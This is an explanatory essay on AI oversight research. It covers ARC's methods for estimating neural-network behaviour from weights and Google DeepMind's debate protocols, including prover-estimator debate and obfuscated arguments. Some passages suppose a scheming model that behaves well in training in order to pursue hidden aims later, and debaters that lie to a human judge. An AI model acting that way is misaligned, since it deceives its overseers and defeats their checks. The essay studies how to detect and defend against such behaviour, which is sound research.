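ARC gives an example of why such a method might keep up with sampling. By a simple argument, a circuit with 100 inputs should output 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. The gap may arise because gates share inputs, which an explanation can include. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. That coincidence has no explanation, but once π specifies which ten inputs matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 cases, which is less work than drawing 10,000 samples.

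An explanation is no help if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture, in which another algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains. This algorithm may take about as long as the training itself, but ARC thinks doubling the computation would be worthwhile to avoid catastrophe. Winer's reason for watching the training is that most cryptographers believe people can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its finished code than from its inputs and outputs. Similarly, in the factoring example from debate, anybody who watched the multiplication could have written down the two primes.

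### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC first met the target in 2025 on some purely mathematical problems, such as estimating the fraction of random points that lie on the right side of every one of a set of random planes. In May 2026 it published a result for neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer below and then applies a simple function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs were drawn from a bell curve. The task was to estimate the average of each output.

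The method, cumulant propagation, extends the circuit calculation and never runs an input through the network. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances, like the 1/16 in the circuit. Higher-order ones describe relationships among three or more values and are all zero for a perfect bell curve.

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which have average 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
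2. At each weighted sum, it updates the cumulants using the weights.
3. At each ReLU it has to approximate. Suppose a neuron's sum follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Applying ReLU to the average gives 0, but the average after ReLU is about 0.4, because the positive values survive and the negative ones become zero. The algorithm therefore needs the spread as well as the average. A series expansion supplies the new cumulants up to some maximum order K.
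4. It repeats this for every layer and returns the averages at the end.

A naive version of step 3 does badly because a neuron's statistical relationship with itself is much stronger than its relationship with any other neuron. Wu and colleagues handle terms that relate a neuron to itself separately. When they removed this refinement and one other, the error no longer shrank as networks got wider.

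They proved that for a network of width n and fixed depth, the best version reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU and requires a small error, with ε² at most of order 1/n². It also doesn't establish an advantage at any particular width, so they tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to compute the reference answer. At that width, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four (about 330,000 weights). With eight hidden layers, the method fell behind sampling once K reached 4.

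These factors are measured in arithmetic operations. In wall-clock time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling because ARC had made little effort to optimise the code.

The test on rare events matters more for safety. Wu and colleagues asked how often a neuron's value would exceed 3 in a network with four hidden layers. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, an event rarer than about one in 5,695 will usually not appear, and sampling does worse than guessing zero. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for events a hundred times rarer, at about one in 570,000. This is good evidence that a computer can estimate a risk from a network's weights without observing the event. But these networks were untrained, so nothing had shaped them to hide it.

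Wu and colleagues also used the estimates for training. They taught a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide by adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimated error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### Deeper networks and a failed conjecture

ARC then invited others to improve on its method in a contest. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) conceded that the method breaks down as networks get deeper, but predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. Contestants could use anything, including AI assistants.

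AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best entries in the first full round, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, tended to be variations of sampling. One team wrote in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that it had been wrong to spend most of its effort on the analytic approach. Its improved form of sampling was 2.2 times better than ordinary sampling for the same computation. For the second round, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive. ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithm, so the first round doesn't refute it, but it does show that the analytic methods' advantage over sampling has so far depended on the shape of the network.

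*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports on a bolder conjecture, that a mechanistic method can always do strictly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error falls like 1/N after N samples, so its total over all N grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The conjecture was that some mechanistic method always keeps the corresponding total finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. The paper gives methods that achieve this for several problems, including random logic formulas. But an internal OpenAI model, working in a collaboration between the two organisations, found and proved a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires a mechanistic method only to match sampling.

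### Trained networks

The safety case for this work depends on trained networks, where ARC has far fewer results. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny models, including a family trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers worked out by hand why a 10-parameter model succeeds on lists of two numbers. From its weights they calculated that it should fail about once in 13,000 times, which is very close to the measured rate. For a 32-parameter model, their method of estimating accuracy was roughly as efficient as sampling. They also studied a 432-parameter model, which handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They identified what several of its neurons do but could not turn this into a good estimate of its accuracy. They wrote that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

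Cumulant propagation drops high-order relationships, which is a problem for trained networks because training can make particular ones important. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Hilton compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, so that it keeps recording which relationships to track. ARC has ideas for the inductive step but expects it to be much harder than the base case. Winer wrote in June that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

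Real inputs are a further obstacle because no formula describes what people type into a chatbot, whereas the random networks took their inputs from a simple one. Winer would learn about the inputs from samples but keep the strict rule for the model, because training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped the world's data to do so.

By late 2026, ARC could beat sampling on wide, shallow networks with random weights, and could roughly match it by hand on a trained network of 32 parameters. It had no automatic method for ordinary trained networks and no working definition of mechanistic anomaly detection. A frontier model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger than the small network its researchers failed to explain.

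### Is full explanation a realistic goal?

Other interpretability teams have moved away from goals this ambitious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from reverse-engineering networks to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now prioritises work likely to help safety within about 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate misbehaviour that has already occurred.

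ARC replies that its explanations don't have to make sense to people. An explanation can be as large and unreadable as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC also now has a target that a computer can score, so AI systems can do much of the searching. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that neural networks differ only in complexity from the systems mathematicians and physicists already explain. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable. The hope is that gradient descent, which finds the behaviours, could also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search.

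David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that such a search would find the explanations that matter most. The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* considers a scheming model, one that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. A search with limited capacity will concentrate on whatever explains the model's good performance. The scheming doesn't affect that performance, but neither do countless harmless facts about the model, so the search would have to pick out the scheming from among them. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones. The results on random networks don't address this objection, because random networks have no hidden aims.

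Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The case for trying anyway is that existing safety methods have, by his guess, a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and few people are preparing an alternative. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

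## Repairing debate by writing out the whole argument

While ARC worked on reading a model's knowledge, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras at Google DeepMind revised the rules of debate. Their paper *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, posted in 2023 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, avoids obfuscated arguments by making a debater write out its argument in full. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgments however long the solution is. The dishonest debater can have unlimited computing power and still lose.

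### Human judgment as an oracle

In this theory, a task is a program M, a list of instructions, some of which require human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to search for studies, drop any with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. A computer can run the statistics, but a person has to judge whether a flaw is "clear".

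An oracle O represents human opinion. It is a function that answers any small question in one step, and nobody can see how it works. The debaters are language models that have learned a lot about what people think, so they consult the oracle by predicting what a person would say, which takes up nobody's time. When the judge consults it, a real person answers. The theory assumes that debaters can predict people's answers accurately, but not that they will report their predictions honestly.

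Complexity theorists already knew how a weak checker could verify the work of a single powerful, untrusted machine. But their methods require a precise mathematical definition of the task, and nobody has one for human judgment. The main theorems behind those methods are false when the computation includes a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make up for this by having a second machine compete with the first.

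### Checking a single step

The basic protocol has three steps.

1. Debater A writes out a transcript of the whole program, including a prediction for every human judgment.
2. Debater B points to one line that it says is wrong, either because A didn't follow the instructions or because a person would have answered differently.
3. The judge reads that line and the earlier lines it depends on, and asks a person at most one question. If the line is correct, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

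Suppose the caffeine transcript has 10,000 lines, and a study is rejected on line 6,212 for a clear flaw. B challenges the line, the judge shows a person the relevant details of the study, and the person sees no such flaw. A loses without anyone having to look at the other 9,999 lines.

If A is honest, every line is correct and B has no error to point to. If A is lying, B runs the program itself and compares the result with A's transcript until it reaches the first line that differs. Every earlier line is correct, so this one must be wrong. For a program of T steps, this takes time proportional to T log T, where the logarithm accounts for the time spent keeping track of positions in the transcript.

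A liar can't use the factoring trick under these rules. A person can't judge in one step whether a huge interval contains a factor of x, so the liar would have to write out the divisions, and would never finish if x were hundreds of digits long. Obfuscated arguments depend on subclaims that nobody has worked out, and a complete transcript doesn't contain any.

The protocol also works when the AI has to come up with the plan. First, A writes a proposed solution with a justification, and M becomes the instructions for checking them.

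In another version, A first states only what the computer's memory should contain halfway through the run. B says which half contains the error, and they keep halving until a single step is left, as in the debate about counting primes. Unlike in that debate, B can find the half with the error by running the program, which takes a number of steps proportional to T over all the rounds.

People answer the judge's questions only during training. Once the model is in use, B keeps checking A's work, and the developer trusts A's answer unless B objects.

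### When people disagree or make mistakes

People would disagree about whether a study's flaw is clear, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the oracle as random. A now states a probability for each judgment, say 3/4 that a person would call the flaw clear. To turn this into a yes or no, separate copies of the two debaters each pick a random number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, and the transcript records a yes if the result is below A's probability. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, which is below 3/4, so the answer is yes. If either debater picks at random, the other can't influence the result. B can stop the debate at any line and dispute A's probability, and the judge then asks a sample of people. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the stated probability.

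Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long program. The theorem therefore requires the program to be K-Lipschitz, which means that for any other oracle O′,

|P[M with O outputs 1] − P[M with O′ outputs 1]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average of many yes-or-no answers with their XOR, which depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to answer no, and then each person's chance of answering yes rises to 0.1%. The expected share of yeses rises by 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of an odd number of yeses rises from zero to about 43%. No one could estimate people's opinions precisely enough to make a calculation of the XOR useful.

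The number of human judgments grows with K², not with the length of the program. For a program of a million steps, this saves work only if K is well below 1,000. The number can be large even when K is constant. With K = 1, the judge in the published proof collects about 20 million answers on the disputed line. The honest side is then guaranteed to win at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure. Because the proof is about growth rates, these numbers are a poor guide to how many judgments a practical version would need.

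Questions that most people get wrong are harder to handle than random disagreement, because asking more people doesn't help. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes letting B overrule the human answer on any questions it chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, A can then win only with an argument that would survive that many mistakes anywhere. However, it is hard to decide what counts as "all questions". People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions, nearly all of which people get wrong.

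If an argument is that sturdy, the judge may not need a second debater. If at least 1% of the human answers in a transcript must be wrong to change the verdict, a judge who checks 500 answers at random has less than a 1% chance of missing a lie that changes it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) develop this idea into protocols with a single AI. Later questions can depend on earlier answers, which makes this harder because the AI must also prove that it asked the right questions. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to avoid debate's assumptions that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. But it can't work for every program. If a single wrong answer among a million can reverse the verdict, random checks will almost certainly miss it, whereas an opponent can point to it directly.

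### The cost of a complete transcript

Under this protocol, debaters must write out the whole argument rather than follow a single path through it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their later prover-estimator paper that, in the software example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

Brown-Cohen and Irving examined this extra work in their 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. They argue that everything an AI does can be broken into steps a person can judge, because human judgment and the AI's reasoning are both computations, and by a widely held thesis any computation can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. A polynomial slowdown can still be impractical. If an AI needs n steps and the human version needs n³, 1,000 steps become a billion. A model may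 also have learned a quick rule from its training data that could be justified to a person only by an argument about as long as the data. This problem is close to Christiano's reason for leaving debate, and doubly-efficient debate doesn't solve it.

To study such cases, Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle, which represents what the debaters know and the judge doesn't. It can answer yes, no or "I don't know". Suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The complete transcript would have a million lines. With recursion, A could write the 1,000-line version, B could pick one line, and A could expand only that line, so they would write about 2,000 lines.

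This brings obfuscation back, because A can fill its short transcript with confident answers to questions that the second oracle answers with "I don't know". B then has to expand all 1,000 lines to find a wrong one, so the debate again takes a million steps.

A tentative remedy was to let B give A a similar problem whose answer B secretly knows. In the factoring case, B multiplies two primes it has chosen and gives the product to a fresh copy of A that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy wrongly claims that an interval contains no factor, B can reveal the factor. For this to work, B must be able to make such problems, and A must be unable to tell them from the ones that arise in the debate.

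Brown-Cohen and Irving found cases where B can't make puzzles with known solutions without solving them first. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only practical way to get a chosen output is to keep trying inputs. If a puzzle asks for an input that gives a fixed output, B has to find that input by trial. But if the output can vary from puzzle to puzzle, B can pick an input, compute its hash and use that as the target. Brown-Cohen and Irving found no general rule for telling when B can make puzzles with known solutions.

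A reader of the post also asked why the fresh copy couldn't say "I don't know". That answer would count against A only if B's problem was about as hard as the original. Brown-Cohen and Irving replied that they didn't know how to express this condition in a useful form, and that they had a different protocol with better properties on the way.

### How much the judge has to read

Debate theorists have since worked out how little of a transcript the judge needs to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., February 2026) defines a problem's debate query complexity as the fewest bits of the question and transcript combined that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays perfectly.

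Their simplest bound applies to a problem that a circuit of s logic gates can solve, where each gate has two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂ s bits, then the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of

log₂ s + 3.

A circuit of 1,048,576 gates has 2²⁰ of them, so the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

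The same idea proves the logarithmic bound for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. In an ordinary debate, the judge might have to read the whole transcript and do a long calculation to reach a verdict. But that calculation is also a circuit, so the debaters can add a final stage in which Alice writes it out and Bob points to a faulty gate.

For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the judge reads around 20 bits in total. That is also about the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the question. Their upper bound can be higher, and is about 43 bits if the judge's calculation needs a trillion gates. Both numbers are tiny, but they cover only the bits read. The researchers leave open how many questions about human values a judge would also need to ask.

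This doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters. That assumption hardly matters for a circuit of a million gates, which any laptop can evaluate, but it matters a great deal for the hardest problems in PSPACE, where the honest debater must find perfect moves in a game with exponentially many continuations before the judge reads anything. In the factoring example, an all-powerful honest debater would factor x. A real one might not know which gate to name, even if the judge had only 23 bits to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the logarithmic bound holds for debaters with limited computing power.

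## Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is a form of recursive debate that Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in June 2025. In it, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. One debater, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then has to find a wrong probability. If neither debater knows where the flaw is, the prover can't reliably do this and gains almost nothing from the argument.

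The debate again follows a single path, so nobody has to write out the whole argument, which doubly-efficient debate requires. But an honest prover needs an argument that holds up despite small doubts about its parts. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which changed both the definition of a sturdy argument and the resources the protocol requires.

### The rules

In the revised protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters split a claim d times before a person judges anything.

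1. The prover answers the question yes or no. The estimator gives a probability p that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right, which the protocol records as a = 1, −1 or 0. It also splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule M, such as "yes if most of the subclaims are true", combines the answers.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
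4. A trusted random process draws one combination. M turns it into a verdict v on the claim, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prover receives a reward proportional to a(v − p), and the estimator loses the same amount.
5. The prover picks one subclaim. The debate continues on it, and the estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the new p.
6. After the last split, a person judges the chosen subclaim, and the human answer replaces v.

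Steps 2 to 4 check whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims are consistent with its probability for the claim. If it calls a claim 20% likely but gives the subclaims probabilities that make the claim 90% likely, the prover can gain reward by saying that 20% is too low. The prover loses the same amount if it names the wrong direction. A copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the details for the final human judgment, so the prover can't tailor them to the path the debate took.

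The prover's total reward is

R = ρ^−(d+1) · m + Σ ρ^−k · a_k(v_k − p_k),

where the rounds k count down from d to 0. The number ρ limits how fragile the prover's arguments may be, and a smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. Each round counts ρ times as much as the one before, so the human judgment at the end counts most. The small opening term rewards a correct first answer: the random process draws yes with probability p, and m is 1 if the draw matches the prover's answer and 0 otherwise.

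### When neither side can find the flaw

In the simplest obfuscated argument, the prover claims that ten subclaims are all true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which, much as in the factoring example.

The estimator can now say that the main claim is certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Its probability for each subclaim is therefore 90%. Suppose a person can judge the subclaims directly. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1. One time out of ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average it gains

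0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The average is the same if the prover says "too high". With q subclaims, the estimator's probability is usually off by 1/q. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the usual error falls to 1/q².

The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of answers because a separate 90% for each subclaim would conflict with its estimate for the main claim. Ten independent subclaims at 90% would all be true about 35% of the time, which contradicts calling the main claim certainly false. The prover could earn a reward for pointing this out. The estimator can avoid the contradiction by saying that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false.

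If the prover can narrow the flaw down to the first five subclaims, it could pick the sixth, argue that 90% is too low, and gain 0.1 every time. But the estimator is meant to be the same model or a similar one, so it can narrow the flaw down too. It would then give 80% to each of the first five subclaims and 100% to the rest, which would remove the prover's advantage.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare the situation to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task in one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say exactly where they are, and the programmer may not know either. A reviewer in the estimator's role can assign low probabilities to claims that particular parts work. An honest programmer can answer with many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

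### How sturdy an argument has to be

The estimator can also use this kind of vague doubt against a true claim. If a tiny doubt about each subclaim is enough to make the main claim look false, a dishonest estimator can reject it while giving a nearly correct estimate for each subclaim. ρ-stability limits how much the estimator can gain this way.

Let z* be the correct answers to the subclaims and z a combination drawn from the estimator's probabilities. The split is ρ-stable if, whatever those probabilities are,

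P[M(z) ≠ M(z*)] ≤ ρ · max_i P[z_i ≠ z*_i].

If the estimator's probability for every subclaim is within 1 percentage point of the truth, its implied probability for the main claim is within ρ points. The estimator may assume any pattern of errors, including one in which many subclaims are wrong together.

Suppose the claim is that most of 300 studies support a treatment, and in fact 200 do. The claim stops being true only if at least 50 of those 200 studies turn out not to support it. If the estimator doubts each by 1%, the expected number of failures among the 200 is 2. Let P be the probability of 50 or more failures. Those cases alone contribute at least 50P to the expected number, so

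50P ≤ 2, and P ≤ 4%.

A 1% doubt about each study can therefore produce at most a 4% doubt about the claim, so ρ = 4. The estimator can reach this limit by assigning a 4% probability to a random quarter of the 200 supporting studies being wrong together. The same calculation gives ρ = 4 whenever two thirds of a large group of studies agree.

If all the studies agree, half of them have to fail before the claim does, and ρ falls to 2. If only 50 out of 99 agree, a single failure is enough and ρ is 50. An argument whose q steps must all hold has ρ = q, because the estimator can spread its doubt equally across the steps. With 30 such steps, about as many as in the honest arguments from 2020, a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 30% doubt about the conclusion.

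### Why an honest prover wins

Completeness is the guarantee that a true claim can win, and it needs stability. It also needs the prover to know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up, a condition the paper calls provability. If both hold, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, including one with unlimited computing power.

A small example shows why the estimator can't avoid this loss. The prover correctly claims that most of six trials support a treatment. Four do, and if any one of those four didn't, the result would be a tie, so ρ = 4. The claim is split once, and then a person judges one trial. The guaranteed reward is 1/16.

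| What the estimator does | Opening reward | Consistency check | Human judgment | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Calls the claim 20% likely, then tells the truth about the trials | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Calls the claim 20% likely and doubts each supporting trial by 20% | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

In the last row, the estimator gives an 80% chance that exactly one of the four supporting trials is bad. This makes the claim 20% likely, so the estimates pass the consistency check. But the prover can then pick any of the four trials, argue that its 80% chance of being sound is too low, and win 0.2 when a person confirms that it is sound. If the estimator instead estimates the trials correctly, the prover wins 0.8 at the consistency check, which has a weight of 1/4, so the estimator loses 0.2 either way.

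The general proof works in the same way. Let e_k be the size of the estimator's error about the claim in round k. The prover always continues with the subclaim about which the estimator is most wrong, so stability means that the verdict implied by the subclaims is at most ρ·e_(k−1) from the truth. The expected reward in round k is then at least

ρ^−k · (e_k − ρ·e_(k−1)).

When we add up the rounds, the prover's possible loss in one round cancels with its gain in the next, leaving ρ^−d · e_d. The opening reward adds ρ^−(d+1) · (1 − e_d). The total is smallest when e_d is 0, where it equals 1/ρ^(d+1).

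The paper requires only one stable version of the argument. A prover that tries fragile versions will lose on average, so training should push it towards the stable one. If no stable version exists, the prover loses even when its claim is true.

### Why a dishonest prover loses

Soundness is the guarantee that a false claim can be beaten. It doesn't need stability, and it doesn't need either debater to be able to answer the subclaims. For any prover, there is an estimator that holds its expected reward to

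P[the prover's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small number that shrinks as the estimator gets larger. A prover that always lies can expect at most η. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety: if an argument is unstable, the protocol errs towards rejecting it.

The proof constructs the estimator gradually, with the prover's strategy held fixed. It starts with arbitrary probabilities and searches for a test, made from a few calls to the prover, that can tell them from the truth on average. If it finds one, it shifts the probabilities to remove the difference and searches again. The finished estimator is a record of all these shifts. This process is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving guesses in small steps, so the number of shifts needed is bounded. Once no test works, the prover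 can't gain much by saying the probabilities are too high or too low.

Nobody can use this construction to train a model, because each shift requires the true answers, which may take exponential computing power to find. The theorem therefore proves that a reasonably small estimator exists but gives no practical way to find it. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes an exponential-time search as probably necessary and asks researchers to prove this or find natural assumptions that avoid it. Ordinary training might still find a good estimator, as it often finds networks that no theorem guarantees it will find, but only experiments can settle whether it does.

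### The equilibrium and the average

The estimator in this proof is a response to one particular prover. The guarantee therefore concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. Here the prover leads. Write u_P and u_E for the two players' expected rewards, s* for the prover's equilibrium strategy and f(s) for the estimator's response to a strategy s. The pair is an equilibrium, up to a tolerance α, if for every s and every estimator strategy t

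u_E(s, f(s)) ≥ u_E(s, t) − α,
u_P(s*, f(s*)) ≥ u_P(s, f(s)) − α.

The first line means that the estimator can't improve its response by more than α. The second means that the prover can't gain more than α by switching strategies, given how the estimator would respond. If the honest argument is stable and the prover knows the answers to its subclaims on nearly every question, and if η and α are small enough, then the prover answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium.

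A dominant strategy would be better, because it works whatever the opponent does. The honest prover's strategy wins against any estimator, but the estimator may need a new strategy whenever the prover changes. In a real training run, a prover might benefit from a new kind of lie until the estimator learns to counter it. Li, Xun and colleagues argue in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) that training for a dominant strategy is much more stable and tractable.

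The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Suppose the estimator gives 90% to each of 1,000 claims that look alike to both debaters, and 900 of them are true. The prover can't gain from these probabilities on average, but 100 of the claims are still false, and the score in any one debate may favour the wrong side. So a developer can use the protocol to decide which policy to reward over many debates, but not to reliably settle a particular question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at first believed some such averaging was necessary. Li and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the revised paper, have since designed a protocol that doesn't need it. They also show that ρ is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists had already studied.

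### What the guarantees cost

With ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. The human judgment alone can change the score by up to 1 in a single debate, so training has to detect a small average advantage among much larger random changes.

The estimator's size, measured in steps that may each call the prover, grows in proportion to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

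where n is the length of the question. The exponential factor comes from listing every combination of answers to q subclaims. For q = 2, the factor q·2^(3q) is 128. For q = 6 it is about 1.6 million, and for q = 10 it is about 10.7 billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant that doesn't grow with the question. The example with 300 studies is fine as an illustration of stability, but no estimator could handle it in one split, because 2^900 has 271 digits.

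The error η has to be small compared with the honest prover's reward, or lying might still increase it. A prover that is wrong on a share γ of questions can expect a reward of at most (1 − γ)/4,096 + η, while one that is always right can expect at least 1/4,096. To make sure that being wrong on more than 1% of questions lowers the expected reward, η can be at most 1/409,600, so 1/η² is at least about 168 billion.

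These numbers show that the saving is for very large arguments, but they don't predict how much computation a practical system would need, because the theorem omits constant factors and gives only an upper bound. With six subclaims per split and a depth of 5, a complete argument has only 7,776 final subclaims, and checking them all would be much easier than running an estimator of the size in the theorem. As the depth d increases, the bound for ρ = 4 grows like 16^d, while the complete argument grows like q^d, where q is the number of subclaims per split. By this bound, the protocol saves work at large depths only if q is greater than 16, and at q = 17 the factor q·2^(3q) is already above 10¹⁶. A trained estimator might need far less computation, because it could learn patterns without listing every combination, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

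### The error in the first version

The June 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the third subclaim is true given the answers to the first two. Its definition covered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were all close to the truth. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the overall chance that each subclaim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the old definition caused an error in the main theorem, and that the revised paper's last three authors, Lijie Chen (UC Berkeley), Jiawei Li (UT Austin) and Zhiyang Xun (UT Austin), found and fixed it.

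The two definitions can give very different answers for the same argument. In the example of the 200 supporting studies, the estimator has a 1% doubt about each. If its doubt about a study stays at 1% whatever the other studies show, the chance of 50 failures is negligible. But the estimator might instead assign a 4% chance to a quarter of the studies failing together. Its overall doubt about each study is still 1%, but if it supposes that many have failed, it doubts the others much more. The new definition includes estimators like this, which the old one excluded.

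Arguments look less robust under the new definition. The old one required ρ to be below 1, so errors in the subclaims led to smaller errors in the main claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example that if the estimator assigns 90% probability to each subclaim, it should assign, say, 95% to the main claim. The new definition doesn't guarantee this for a majority vote. Even when all the evidence supports the same conclusion, 90% for each subclaim guarantees only 80% for the main claim.

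The original paper also proved that an argument has a stable version if every human judgment in it has enough independent pieces of supporting evidence. The proof used a majority vote over the evidence, an error-correction method that John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. That result relied on the old definition. Under the new one, the estimator can claim that the evidence will all fail together, so the margin of agreement matters more than independence.

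The correction also increased the computation the estimator needs. The exponential factor had been 2^(2q), so for q = 10 the computation rose about a thousandfold. The new definition does allow ρ above 1, which admits arguments whose steps must all hold. These were previously excluded. With q steps at each split, however, ρ^d equals q^d, the size of the complete argument, so the debate saves no computation over checking every step.

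### Did the protocol solve the 2020 problem?

When the protocol came out, Beth Barnes commented that the technical work was impressive but did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. Barnes also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation*, a bit misleading and believed it would be changed, but the July 2026 revision kept it. Irving agreed with Barnes's comment, and Brown-Cohen and Irving had already written that the paper did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

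Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about scalable oversight, asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds, given that a dishonest prover could no longer win by obfuscation. Barnes answered that the difficulty had always been completeness. A judge can easily get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem posed in 2020 was how to accept large honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look like them, and Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the original post.

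This criticism still holds after the correction. A long honest argument with many necessary steps earns very little under the new definition, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments. But the protocol rejects far fewer good arguments than a policy of distrusting every long argument would, because an honest prover with a stable argument can still win.

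Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One is that the problem rarely comes up in practice. It may be hard to build an obfuscated argument for an arbitrary claim, or there may be a short, stable argument for most things debaters know. The human debaters in the OpenAI experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Barnes mentioned a counterexample from Christiano, a model that learns to translate a language without any human translations, but thought such cases might be relatively rare.

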